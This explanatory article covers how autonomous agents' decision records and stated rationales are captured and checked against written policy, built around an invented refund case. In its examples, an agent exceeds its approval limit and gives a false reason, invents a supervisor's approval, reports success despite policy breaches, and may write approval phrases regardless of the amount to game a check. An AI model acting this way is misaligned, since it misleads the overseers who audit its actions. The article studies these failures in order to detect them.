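# Recording the reasons for an autonomous system's actions and checking them against written policy

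## Decision records, rationales and policy constraints

An autonomous agent is a computer system that chooses and takes actions with little human intervention. Examples include driverless cars and the customer-service programs that companies build on large language models. The organisations that run these systems usually have written rules about what they may do, such as how much money a program can pay out on its own or when it has to ask a person. To know whether an agent followed those rules and why it acted as it did, an organisation needs a record of each decision and a method for comparing that record with the rules. Software can do part of the comparison. Much of the vocabulary for the rest comes from administrative law and the philosophy of action. Scholars in these fields studied the reasons that officials and other people give for their actions long before autonomous agents existed.

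### Terms

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes an agent as a system that pursues a goal by perceiving its environment, reasoning in steps and acting. Its example is a simple banking agent with four tools, for reading a balance and withdrawing, depositing and transferring money. A *tool call* is a structured request that gives the name of a tool and its inputs, such as "transfer funds, $50, from account A to account B".

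The tool's reply goes back to the agent, which then picks its next step. A *trace* is the growing list of everything that happens in one run. It starts with the user's request, and many systems also keep any reasoning the model writes out along the way. *HyperTool* (2026), a paper on tool use, defines the update as hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ∪ {(aₜ, oₜ)}, which means that step t adds the action aₜ and the observation oₜ that came back to the existing trace hₜ.

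A *rationale* is the reason an agent states for an action, either as free text ("the customer asked me to cover the rent") or in fixed fields. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, call free-form rationales "neither authorization nor reliable introspection". An agent does not gain permission by claiming to have it, and its account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

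A *decision record* is a structured entry for one decision, with the action, the facts and rule relied on, the stated reason, the outcome and the policy version. A trace of forty steps may contain only one decision. The design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) produces one record per decision and lists the policy clauses responsible, so that an auditor can follow a disputed outcome back to its clause. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, would reserve decision records for matters that were in some way unsettled. An ordinary event log is enough when nothing was unsettled, such as when a program looks up a parcel's location.

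A *policy constraint* is an explicit rule set by an organisation on which actions it allows and under what conditions. In one test, Ivanov and colleagues gave an agent the rules of a fictional furniture seller, which required a gross margin of at least 25% and prohibited raising the list price of finished goods.

### A refund on order 1107

An invented case shows how these pieces fit together. A shop has a refund policy, REF-7, now in its third version:

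- The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery.
- A person must approve any refund above $200.
- The money goes back to the original payment method.
- The customer must first confirm the amount.
- The policy allows "reasonable" goodwill exceptions.

A customer asks for a refund on order 1107, which arrived 22 days ago. The agent refunds $240 and records the reason as "within the window and below the approval limit". The shop has no approval on file.

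On a plain reading, the action did not comply with REF-7, because $240 is above $200 and nobody approved it. The agent claimed no goodwill exception, and nothing in the policy allows goodwill to replace an approval.

Only one of the two stated reasons agrees with the facts and the policy. Twenty-two days is inside the window, but $240 is not below the limit.

A reader cannot tell from the sentence alone whether those reasons caused the action. The agent may have misread the limit, or it may have given in to an insistent customer and then written something to fill the field.

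The three answers vary independently, as some variations on the case show. Each assumes that the agent met the other conditions of REF-7.

| Variation | Action complies? | Reasons agree with facts and policy? | Reasons caused the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240, no approval. The agent took the limit to be $250 and wrote "below the approval limit" | No | No | Yes |
| $150 on day 22. The agent wrote "a supervisor approved this", and no supervisor had | Yes | No | Unknown |
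| $150 on day 22. The agent wrote "within the window and below the limit", but paid because the customer threatened a bad review | Yes | Yes | No |
| $240, no approval. The agent wrote "within the window" and considered nothing else | No | Yes, but they leave out the limit | Yes |

An audit that checks only actions would pass the $150 refund with the invented approval, since a refund of that size needs no approval. The shop should still be concerned, because the agent may also invent approvals when they are required.

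The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws similar distinctions for human action, separating the reasons that favour an action from those that motivate it and those that explain it. A government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, such as reducing child obesity, yet impose the tax because a few ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar alternatives. The motivating reason then differs from the favouring one, as with the refund issued for fear of a bad review. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing but does not justify it, much as the agent's mistaken $250 limit explains its action without justifying it.

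Ivanov and colleagues tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks in a working business-management system. One task had a rule to order only from American vendors, but the agent wrote code that accepted any vendor whose name contained "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst", without checking the address. If the agent had given "American vendors only" as its reason, that reason would have matched the rule but misdescribed how it selected vendors.

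### Explanation and justification

Someone who asks "Why did the agent refund $240?" may want an *explanation* or a *justification*. An explanation describes how the decision arose, and a justification shows why it is acceptable. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science findings, notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision process. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) starts from an older definition of an explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility". For order 1107, the explanation might be that the model had the wrong limit. A justification would have to cite clauses of REF-7 and facts that satisfy them.

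In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that justification is what people subject to a decision need. Górski discusses credit scoring and compares it with judicial decisions. The parties to a court case want the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them. Nobody asks which of the judge's neurons fired or what mood the judge was in. A court also can't justify a ruling just by reporting that an expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score.

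This is convincing for a customer who wants to contest a refusal. It is less convincing for the shop, which also has to know how its agent will handle future requests. A justification that played no part in the decision does little to predict this, even if it is sound. Górski acknowledges that language models can write justifications that seem convincing and are also prone to present false information as fact. The sentence on order 1107 has the form of a justification but is easy to read as an explanation.

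### Four properties of a record

Brandes separates four properties of a decision record that are easy to run together.

*Conformance* means that a record has the required fields and passes mechanical consistency checks. The record of order 1107 conforms if it contains an amount, a rule and a reason, and if, for example, its creation date does not precede the refund. These checks are easy to pass. In a sample of 25 published statements of reasons from online platforms, Brandes found one with the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts, which would pass a test for blank fields.

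*Adequacy* is whether the contents are specific enough for a reader to use. "Refund in line with policy" would fill the field but wouldn't help a reader. The agent's actual sentence is better, although half of it is false, because it makes two claims that someone can test. Adequacy has to be judged by a reader who understands the rule, because a generic check can't distinguish a specific answer from a stock phrase.

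A decision record has *fidelity* if its account of the decision is true, meaning that the agent considered the listed facts and applied the listed rule at the listed time. Brandes showed how little mechanical checks can do to establish this by taking the record of a decision on which reviewers had disagreed and rewriting the dissent as agreement. The false version passed every check and read well. Any procedure that examines only the record must give the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. Detecting the false record requires outside evidence, such as an *independent record*, which is a log of the same actions written by a party or component that the agent cannot alter.

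*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides the checking between software and experts. The software compares the tool calls an agent reports with those a separate component intercepted, which exposes fabricated and hidden calls. The experts review whether the agent's stated intentions were correct. If an agent investigating a network fault says it wanted to rule out DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, the log can confirm that it ran a DNS check but can hardly confirm that this was the reason. This causal part of fidelity, whether the stated reason produced the action, is called *faithfulness*.

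*Merits* refers to whether the decision was right, regardless of how well it was recorded. A bad decision can still have an excellent record. If the agent really believed that $240 was below the limit, a record that gives the amount, the limit and that mistaken belief is true, and anyone who compares the two numbers will find the error. Brandes points out that European Union law also separates the two matters, since its Court of Justice treats an inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, distinct from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

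### When a check can run

A *verifier* is a program or model that compares an action or a rationale with the policy and returns a verdict. What it can prevent depends on when it runs.

Running the check before the action requires a *gateway*, a component that every refund must pass through before it takes effect. The gateway holds the call for $240 while the verifier looks for an approval. The verifier finds none, so the refund doesn't go through. Zhu and Wang's design also checks the agent's reasons at this point. It blocks the call if a claim contradicts the facts on the server, sends it to review if a claim is incomplete or uncertain, and leaves it eligible to proceed if all the claims match. Matching claims never give the agent permissions it lacked. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) puts a gate in the same place to check that the action has the right target. If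 the customer's description fits two orders, the agent has to ask which one. Checks of this kind can use only what is known before the action, and they add a step to every refund, including proper ones.

Some violations appear only when several actions in a run are taken together. Suppose the agent pays the $240 as two refunds of $120, and the shop applies its limit to the total for an order. Each payment is within the limit by itself. A verifier that keeps a running total stops the second payment, but the first $120 has already been paid.

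A check after the action cannot prevent that action, but it can still lead the shop to recover the money, repair the agent and look for the same fault in other orders. It can also use facts that did not exist earlier, such as the bank's confirmation of which card received the payment. The five-plane architecture stores the policy, the action and its context so that an auditor can rerun the decision and get the same result. In that design, nobody edits a finished record, and a correction is a new record that refers to the old one.

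An agent's own report cannot replace a later check. In tests by Ivanov and colleagues, the agent almost always reported success. The business software rejected malformed entries but did not block breaches of policy, and only a separate program that compared the final database with the correct one detected the wrong outcomes.

### Reasons given afterwards

It also matters when a reason was given. In the United States, a court reviewing a government agency's action judges it on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court set this rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had approved a utility company's reorganisation on the condition that its managers give up shares they had bought during the process, at cost plus 4% interest. The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had already established, but the Court found that the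 precedents did not go that far. The Commission then defended the order by citing its special experience of reorganisations. The Court would not uphold the order on that basis, because the Commission had not relied on that experience in the order.

The rule decided part of a larger dispute in the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal* (2020). In September 2017 the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, ended DACA, a programme that shielded some people who had come to the country as children from deportation, on the ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after courts had found fault with that explanation, her successor Kirstjen Nielsen defended the decision with further reasons, including several policy reasons. The Court refused to consider the new ones. It held that an agency may elaborate on its original reason or make a new decision on new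 grounds, but may not add new grounds to the old decision. It reasoned that belated reasons may be merely convenient positions for a lawsuit, and that they force opponents and courts to respond to a changing explanation. The government called the demand for a new decision a useless formality, and Justice Kavanaugh, in partial dissent, thought the rule should restrain only what lawyers argue. The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", so the rule also covers late explanations from agency officials themselves.

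It is debatable how far the *Chenery* rule carries over to a shop. Even American law does not apply it to all stated reasons. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a law-review article, points out that courts uphold statutes and lower-court judgments on grounds other than the stated ones. *Chenery* itself partly explains the difference. Sending a case back to a lower court just to reach the same result on different grounds is wasteful, but a court cannot make a judgment that only the agency has the authority to make.

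REF-7 contains both kinds of question. Because 22 days is less than 30, that part of the refund complies whatever the agent wrote. Deciding whether a goodwill exception is "reasonable" takes judgment. If a manager tells an auditor a month later that the $240 was goodwill, the manager is adding a new reason after the payment. Nothing in the agent's sentence suggests that anyone had considered goodwill when the payment was made. The manager can approve the refund now, as a new decision with its own date.

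Brandes gives the practical argument for recording reasons immediately. A later record may well be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. Recording reasons promptly does not ensure that they are true, since an agent can write a false reason as easily before acting as after.

The discussion below starts with what the refund's record contains, then covers how to translate REF-7 into rules a machine can apply, and systems in which the recorded reason is the rule that determined the decision. It then turns to checking an agent's own account, first against independent facts and then with a language model as the judge. Those checks are worth little if someone can drop or alter records, so log integrity comes next, followed by the harder question of causes. Legal requirements and the limits of the whole approach come last.

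## What a decision record has to contain

An ordinary software log might record the refund on order 1107 in one line, with the time, the name of the refund tool, the amount of $240 and a success code. An engineer can use that line to see whether the payment service was working, but an auditor can't learn from it which version of REF-7 applied, who had authority over the payment or what reason the agent gave.

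Logging tools built for agents capture far more than one line, but much of it is the same kind of information. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies published since 2024. The logging systems they compared usually keep inputs, outputs, timings and the context of a run. Fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action, and many also have incomplete records of handoffs between agents. Software can observe a tool call directly, but a developer has to arrange for reasons and permissions to be exposed and attached to it. Later analysis can't properly replace the missing records. Watson, one tool in the survey, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is an inference rather than something the agent wrote.

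### The fields

A decision record should name the actor and the source of its authority. The shop's agent made the payment, but it got its powers from someone, perhaps a support manager who got them from the head of finance. The evidence record in the five-plane architecture keeps this whole chain of delegation. Each link can pass on only permissions that it holds, so the agent's effective permissions are those common to every link:

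K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here Kᵢ is the set of unexpired permissions at link i. If finance can refund any amount but the manager delegated only refunds of up to $200, the chain shows that the agent had no authority to pay $240 on its own.

The record should give the action as the exact tool call with its arguments. REF-7 requires refunds to go back to the original card, and an entry that said only "Refunded the customer" would not show whether that happened. In the system described in *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), each entry also has an operation identifier that matches it to the agent's request.

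Each fact in a decision record needs a value, a source and a time. The format in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) includes the version of every input source at the moment of decision. If a carrier corrects a delivery date a week later, a reader can still see which date the agent had.

The record needs to identify the rule by its clause and version number. Suppose the shop raises its approval limit to $250 next year. Anyone who then checks a record marked only "REF-7" against the current policy will wrongly pass the $240 refund. Shaw's system stores the result of every rule as well as the policy version. If the data for a rule is missing and the system decides anyway, it marks the rule "not evaluated" instead of "passed".

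The agent's stated reason belongs in its own field, in the agent's words, so that nobody mistakes it for fact. Alternatives and objections need a field too. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) includes arguments, dissent and uncertainty in the record when several agents discuss a decision. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which deals with AI-written descriptions of data, stores each argument separately, with its score before and after human review. It would also require a named reviewer and a rationale for every human intervention. A refund agent working alone will often have considered no alternatives, and "none recorded" is then a better entry than a list of options it never considered.

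The record has to give the full verdict, since a gateway might cut a $240 refund to $200 or hold it for a supervisor, and "allowed" or "denied" would not show either outcome. It also has to show whether the action took place. Shaw sent 155,946 requests to a decision service while deliberately causing crashes and other faults. The service recorded 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second deadline. An auditor therefore can't assume that a recorded permission led to a payment. To address this, the five-plane record has each enforcing component report whether it carried out its instruction.

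Logs almost never have fields for the limits of the decision or the route of challenge. A refund, for instance, doesn't establish that the goods were faulty, so it would be wrong to read it later as an admission. Brömme attaches an explicit limitation to each claim about evidence. A stored approval can show that a person clicked "approve", but not that the person understood the consequences. The route of challenge specifies where to send an objection and the grounds on which the shop will consider it.

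With some invented details added, a full record for order 1107 could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question and time | Whether to refund order 1107; 14 October 2026, 10:42 | Refund software |
| Actor and authority | Refund agent, under the support manager; up to $200 without approval | Permission system |
| Action | Refund $240 to the original card | Tool call |
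| Facts | Delivered 22 September 2026; customer confirmed $240 at 10:41; no approval on file | Carrier, chat and approval systems |
| Rule | REF-7, version 3: 30-day window, approval above $200, original payment method, customer confirmation | Policy store |
| Stated reason | "within the window and below the approval limit" | Agent |
| Typed claims | Days since delivery: 22. Below approval limit: yes. Goodwill exception: no | Agent |
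| Alternatives or objections | None recorded | Agent |
| Verdict and outcome | Agent allowed the refund, with no separate check; payment sent, bank confirmation pending | Refund software |
| Conditions | Delivery date is correct; version 3 is in force | Standard text for REF-7 |
| Limits | Does not establish that the goods were faulty or that a person approved the refund | Standard text for REF-7 |
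| Repeatability | Anyone can recompute the window and the limit; the agent might choose differently on a second run | Standard text for REF-7 |
| Route of challenge | Refunds desk, for the customer or staff, on the facts, the rule or the amount; a supervisor new to the case decides | Standard text for REF-7 |

Someone who never saw the chat can find the fault in this record within a minute, because it shows the amount, the limit and the missing approval next to the agent's claim. The agent wrote only three of the thirteen entries. The shop's other systems already hold the rest, so the agent doesn't need to supply them.

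### Free text, short strings and typed fields

An agent can state its reason at length, in a sentence, or in fixed fields. Several paragraphs of free-form reasoning may include a detail nobody thought to ask about, such as the customer's threat to leave a bad review. A program can store and search such text but can't reliably test it against REF-7 without another language model to interpret it, and few people will read it across thousands of refunds.

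The agent's actual sentence, "within the window and below the approval limit", is a short justification string. A supervisor can read it in seconds and dispute half of it. A program can check whether the string is empty and look for stock phrases by comparing many records. Brandes found stock text this way in the example records supplied with his own record format. The records covered five fields of work, but their challenge sections were worded identically.

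Typed claims let a program check the agent's reasons against the facts. It can compare "below approval limit: yes" with an amount of $240 and a limit of $200 and report a mismatch. The record would be more useful if it also included the limit the agent assumed, since a claimed limit of $250 would suggest that the agent had the wrong limit. But typed fields hold only what their designer expected, and no field in the table above has room for the threatened review. The decision record for a refund should probably have both the sentence and the typed claims, with a link to the longer trace for as long as the shop keeps it.

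### Ten questions and the removal test

Brandes judges whether the list of fields is complete by what a reader needs to do with the record. Given only the record and the items it cites, the reader should be able to explain the resulting status (here, "refunded"), state the limits of what anyone may rely on that status for, re-derive the decision, and challenge it. A sufficient record must also be true.

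Brandes argues from these four uses that a record should answer ten questions. He tests each question by leaving it unanswered in a record that answers the other nine and checking whether the reader loses one of the uses. If the record omits the rule, for example, nobody can re-derive the refund on order 1107. If it doesn't say how to challenge the decision, a customer may see exactly what went wrong and still not know where to complain. Brandes doesn't claim that these ten are the only possible set, and he wrote them with his own earlier format in mind.

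The table lists the questions in shortened form, with the uses that depend on each. The last two columns show the results of a test on European data, described below.

| Question | Uses that need it | Answer in the EU database format | Full answers in 25 real statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Partial | 7 |
| Why was the matter still open? | Explain, bound | None | 0 |
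| What material did the decider use? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Full | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Full | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Full | 7 |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | Full | 25 |
| What does the status not establish? | Bound | Partial | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | None | 1 |
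| Can someone repeat the decision? | Re-derive | None | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | None | 0 |

The record for order 1107 does not explain why the matter was still open. REF-7 requires refunds above $200 to go to a person, so the payment needed someone's judgment. The agent treated it as settled and recorded no open question.

Brandes next examined how much of this an automatic format check can detect. Schema validation tests whether a record has the structure its format prescribes. He wrote three synthetic records, about a dataset label, the release of an image and a change to a clinical-trial registry, and made 164 variants of them, each with one deliberate defect. Validation rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required property and none of the other 113. Of those 113, 60 had an emptied answer, 23 lacked a field required for their subject area,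 and 30 contained a broken relation between fields, such as a creation date ninety days after the decision.

Brandes designed three further checks to catch those 113, and they did. He also wrote the records and the defects, so the counts describe his schema and don't estimate how often validation would catch errors in practice. The study's stronger result is that a record still passed after he emptied it as far as the schema allowed, leaving nothing in any of the 19 fields that answer the ten questions. Making "reason" a required property ensures that every record has a reason field, but the field may be blank.

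All four checks also passed an accurate record of a wrong decision. The rule in that record covered only changes made after a trial had begun enrolling patients, and the system applied it without checking whether enrollment had begun before the change. A general check cannot detect this error, or that $240 matters on order 1107, though a check written for REF-7 would find the problem.

### Real statements of reasons

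The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and to send a version of them to a public database. Brandes used the database's format as a test because he had not designed it. Its 35 attributes cover four of the ten questions fully, two partly and four not at all.

The Act requires the notice sent to the affected user to explain how to seek redress. Only the public copy leaves this out, so the omission is less serious than it looks. One decision can reasonably have different records for different readers.

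The 25 real statements, including the one marked "VIDE", each came from a different platform, and the database received nearly all of them on 2 November 2026. A language model graded the answers and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person coded the answers. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for this. Most of the 18 restated the ground or category, described the process or named no rule. In one of the other seven, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension because the extension requested two named permissions it didn't use. If only a statement of fact about the particular item counts, that is the only full answer, and the number of statements without one rises from 18 to 24.

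Brandes had expected most statements to answer this question in full. Twenty-five statements are far too few to measure a database of more than 4.7 billion, and the gap between the two readings shows how much the result depends on the grader. But the statements do show that platforms can fill in a dedicated field without answering its question. In one statement, the platform explained that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would go through.

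### Recording the argument or the authorisation

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format that records an agent's reasoning as an argument. Each claim has a type, such as factual, causal or practical, which determines what kind of support it needs. The record also lists premises, *warrants* (the assumptions that connect the premises to the conclusion) and *defeaters* (considerations that would overturn it), and it ends in a verdict. For order 1107, the conclusion would be that the refund needs no approval. The premise is that $240 is below the limit, the warrant is that refunds below the limit need no approval, and the defeater is that the limit is $200.

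TRACE's operating rule is "no durable state change without a TRACE record". In an imagined flood rescue, a prediction model gives a boat a 0.92 chance of success through a channel, but the forecast lies outside the conditions for which the model is reliable. The verdict is to defer, and the record notes that a current observation of the channel is missing. A drone then finds debris, and a linked revision rejects the route. In the shop, a verdict of "defer, approval missing" would have been more useful than a bare refusal, because staff would have known to seek approval. A favourable verdict doesn't grant permission in this design. The component that reads the record decides under its own policy and adds its decision to the record.

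Chang and Chang present no performance evaluation, and the flood figures are illustrative. They leave for future work an experiment comparing an agent that uses such records with one that writes to its memory freely. They acknowledge that their automatic checks, like Brandes's, can't establish that an entry is true. The basic record has 33 fields, which seems a lot for a $240 refund. Brandes points out that it still has no field for how long a status lasts, what the status doesn't establish or how to challenge it.

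Faramesh, a gateway for agent actions, goes to the other extreme. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, defines its decision record as seven items:

rᵢ = (seqᵢ, h_A,i, v_P,i, h_S,i, dᵢ, tᵢ, prev_hashᵢ)

Fatmi's decision record contains a sequence number, a hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the relevant system state, the outcome (permit, defer or deny), the time and a link to the previous record. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Fatmi wants decisions that anyone can replay exactly, so the record omits the agent's reasoning, which may differ each time. The shop could run the $240 request against version 3 of REF-7 and get "defer", then against a draft with a $250 limit and get "permit", without paying anyone.

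Fatmi writes that a replay needs no data beyond the record. This seems to conflict with the definition, because nobody can recover an order from its hash. The shop would have to keep the action, the policy text and the system state outside the record. A Faramesh record also has no field for the agent's claim that $240 was below the limit, so an auditor would never learn of that claim.

The five-plane architecture keeps more context. Its evidence record is e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩, where Π is the delegation chain, D(a) the decision on action a, C the policy clauses behind the decision and R the reports on whether each component carried it out. The identifiers χ connect the record to the original request and to other agents' records, and μ is a cryptographic seal. The record is enough to explain why the system permitted a payment but, like Faramesh's, has no field for the agent's reason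 for making it. The shop needs that reason to find out what went wrong on order 1107.

### The costs of recording

In Shaw's system, writing a record before every action took about 45% of the server time per decision at low load. Running on a laptop, the system could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation. A shop's refunds would rarely come near that rate, but a large group of agents that records every tool call might.

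Privacy is harder to deal with. The record of order 1107 identifies a customer and a purchase, and the chat behind it might mention an illness or a divorce. Wang and colleagues suggest removing one type of record at a time to see which types an analysis needs, so that an organisation can keep the smallest sufficient set. The five-plane design can redact a field only before it seals a record, so someone has to decide in advance what is too sensitive to keep. Brömme notes that recording more makes events easier to reconstruct but may bring constraints on retention and deletion. The shop could keep personal details in a separate store with its own deletion date and put only a reference in the record, but once those details are deleted, nobody can re-derive the decision from them.

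Keeping records also changes the behaviour of the people who keep them. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for algorithmic systems and found evidence that some employees resisted the practice. According to Brandes's summary of the survey, most of those who reported a change in their organisation thought it was for the better. Others described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in favourable categories or falsified entries. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

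Agents can also produce records that make them look good. Brömme warns that the agent being evaluated may also be the component that reports what it did. If the shop releases money only when the reason field contains "below the approval limit", an agent that optimises for completed refunds may start writing that phrase whatever the amount. Brömme says a system must always record rejected approvals as well as granted ones. A shop that recorded only completed refunds could miss a case in which the agent asked a supervisor, was refused and paid anyway.

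## Turning a written policy into rules a machine can check

A person reading the record of order 1107 can see that $240 is more than $200, but a program can check this only after someone has rewritten "a person must approve any refund above $200" as a formula and told the program where to find the amount and the approval. A programmer can do this by hand for a policy as short as REF-7. For longer policies, researchers now often use language models to write the formulas, but the models make mistakes.

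### REF-7 as a formula

The first step is to choose *predicates*, which are statements about a refund that are either true or false, and to name the system that supplies each value. The four firm conditions in REF-7 need five values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source | Order 1107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Days since delivery | Carrier's delivery date | 22 |
| a | Amount of the refund | Tool call | $240 |
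| p | A person has approved this refund | Approval system | False |
| m | The money goes to the original payment method | Tool call and payment records | True |
| c | The customer has confirmed this amount | Chat | True |

With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the conditions become:

permit = (d ≤ 30) ∧ (a ≤ 200 ∨ p) ∧ m ∧ c

For order 1107, this gives (22 ≤ 30) ∧ (240 ≤ 200 ∨ false) ∧ true ∧ true. The second condition is false because the amount is over the limit and nobody approved it, so the whole formula is false. The program stops the payment and can report which condition failed. If a supervisor approves the refund, p becomes true and so does the formula. The agent's claim that the refund is "below the approval limit" has no effect, because none of the five values comes from the agent's own account.

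Defining even these few symbols requires decisions that the written policy leaves open. The value a must be the total refunded on the order, or a refund split into two payments could get past the limit. Similarly, p must mean approval of this amount on this order, or a supervisor's approval of $210 could later be used for a payment of $2,000.

The encoding also has to specify what happens when a value is missing. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's work while it is still in progress. Its verifiers return true, false or unknown, where "unknown" means the run so far does not contain enough information. In a system with only two verdicts, the result depends on how the rule is worded. "Block a refund if its amount is above $200 and nobody has approved it" lets an unapproved refund through when the program can't find the amount. "Permit a refund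 only if its amount is at most $200 or someone has approved it" blocks the same refund.

### Clauses that resist encoding

The value c is harder to set than the others because it stands for something said in a conversation. A customer might reply "fine, whatever you think", or say yes once to two refunds. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) met this problem in *NOMOS* when they compiled the policy of a simulated airline, which requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. In the same conversations, 66.3% of an unguarded agent's changes broke the policy if each change needed its own yes, and 36.8% did if one yes could cover a batch of announced changes. The policy also requires the agent to list the details before asking, but the researchers left this out of their checker because a program could not test it.

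The shop could avoid the problem by adding a button marked "Confirm refund of $240", which would give c a definite value. Without the button, a language model has to infer c from the chat and may get it wrong.

The word "reasonable" in the goodwill clause is harder to encode, because no system stores a value for it. The shop could add a predicate g, meaning that a named manager has granted an exception for this order. The program could then check that a manager granted the exception, but not whether the exception was reasonable. The shop could instead replace the word with a numeric limit, such as one late refund per customer per year. That would be a new policy, so the decision belongs to whoever owns REF-7, not the programmer who encodes it.

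Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, measured how much this difference matters. They used a strong language model to translate each policy into a logic program once. For each question, a second model extracted the facts without seeing the policy, and a solver computed the answer. They compared this with giving the second model the whole policy and asking it directly. On airline baggage fees, where the rules concern weights and prices, the three larger models got between 94% and 100% of the totals exactly right with the solver and at most 38% without it. On a workplace-conduct policy, the method made almost no difference (93% to 97% with the solver and 95% or 96% without), because the second model has to judge whether behaviour is acceptable when it extracts the facts, which leaves little for the solver to do.

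All the question-answering models were open-weight and well behind the best of 2026, so stronger ones would probably narrow the gap on baggage fees. On the tax task, all four models, from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, scored exactly 31% with the solver. They shared one logic program, so the most likely cause is an omission in that program. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations were incomplete.

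### Languages for rules

The formula for REF-7 can be written in several languages, which suit different tasks.

*Datalog* is a rule language that began as a way to query databases. The approval clause looks like this:

```
Deny(r) :- Refund(r), Amount(r, a), a > 200, not Approved(r).
```

The rule denies r if r is a refund, its amount is above 200 and the facts include no approval. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so a missing approval counts as no approval. Evaluation always finishes and gives a single result. Rules can also refer to themselves, which makes Datalog well suited to following chains, such as authority delegated from the head of finance to a manager and then to an agent.

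FORGE, the system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), uses this ability to trace influence. It records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to whatever may have influenced it. A Datalog rule can then block an outgoing email if any chain of links leads back to both an untrusted document and a secret file, which can't be determined from the email call alone.

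An *SMT solver* is a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all be true at once. It is most useful before deployment. The shop can use it to check whether any refund with a > 200 and p false satisfies the permit formula. For the formula above, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means no such refund exists. If the encoding wrongly permitted one, the solver could produce an example.

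*Answer set programs* are built for defaults and exceptions. Suppose that order 1107 had arrived 40 days ago, and that the shop treats goodwill as an exception to the 30-day window:

```
refuse(R) :- late(R), not goodwill(R).
```

Given only that the order is late, the program concludes that the shop should refuse. If a manager then records a goodwill exception, the program withdraws that conclusion. Logicians call this *nonmonotonic* reasoning. SMT solvers use classical logic, in which adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. If the SMT version contains the same rule but doesn't specify whether a goodwill exception exists, the solver can't conclude that the shop should refuse, since there might be one. A programmer can fix this by stating that goodwill is false for every order without a recorded exception, but must remember to do the same for each exception in the policy. Datalog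 with "not" handles this example as well as an answer set program does, but answer set programs can also return alternative sets of conclusions when the rules leave a choice open.

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) compared the two approaches by having five language models write programs of each kind and revise them after seeing the solver's output. On a benchmark of defaults, exceptions and conflicting rules, the models averaged 92.9% with answer set programs and 35.8% with SMT, where guessing would score 33.3%. The SMT programs returned "unknown" for 94.5% of the questions, as one would expect if the models had not specified which exceptions were false. SMT did better than answer set programs on problems without defaults, scoring 84.0% against 75.2% on a set of hard logic puzzles. The results cover only programs that models write without help, so they don't show that SMT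 is unable to represent exceptions.

*Policy-as-code* languages are designed for permissions and for people who are not logicians. In Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released, the approval clause could read:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 200 && !context.approved };
```

Cedar has tools that check rules for errors and contradictions, and policy engines of this kind can log which rule decided each request. But Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, identify this as a limitation for agents, whose rules often depend on the order of events. To enforce "the customer must first confirm the amount", the shop's own software would have to record the confirmation and pass it to Cedar with the request.

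### Checking a machine translation

Palumbo and colleagues describe two checks on a translated policy, coverage and faithfulness. *Coverage* means that every requirement in the text has a rule, so REF-7 would fail if nothing in the code mentioned the original payment method. *Faithfulness* means that the text supports every rule, so a rule against refunds on sale items would fail. This sense of faithfulness is unrelated to whether an agent's stated reason caused its action.

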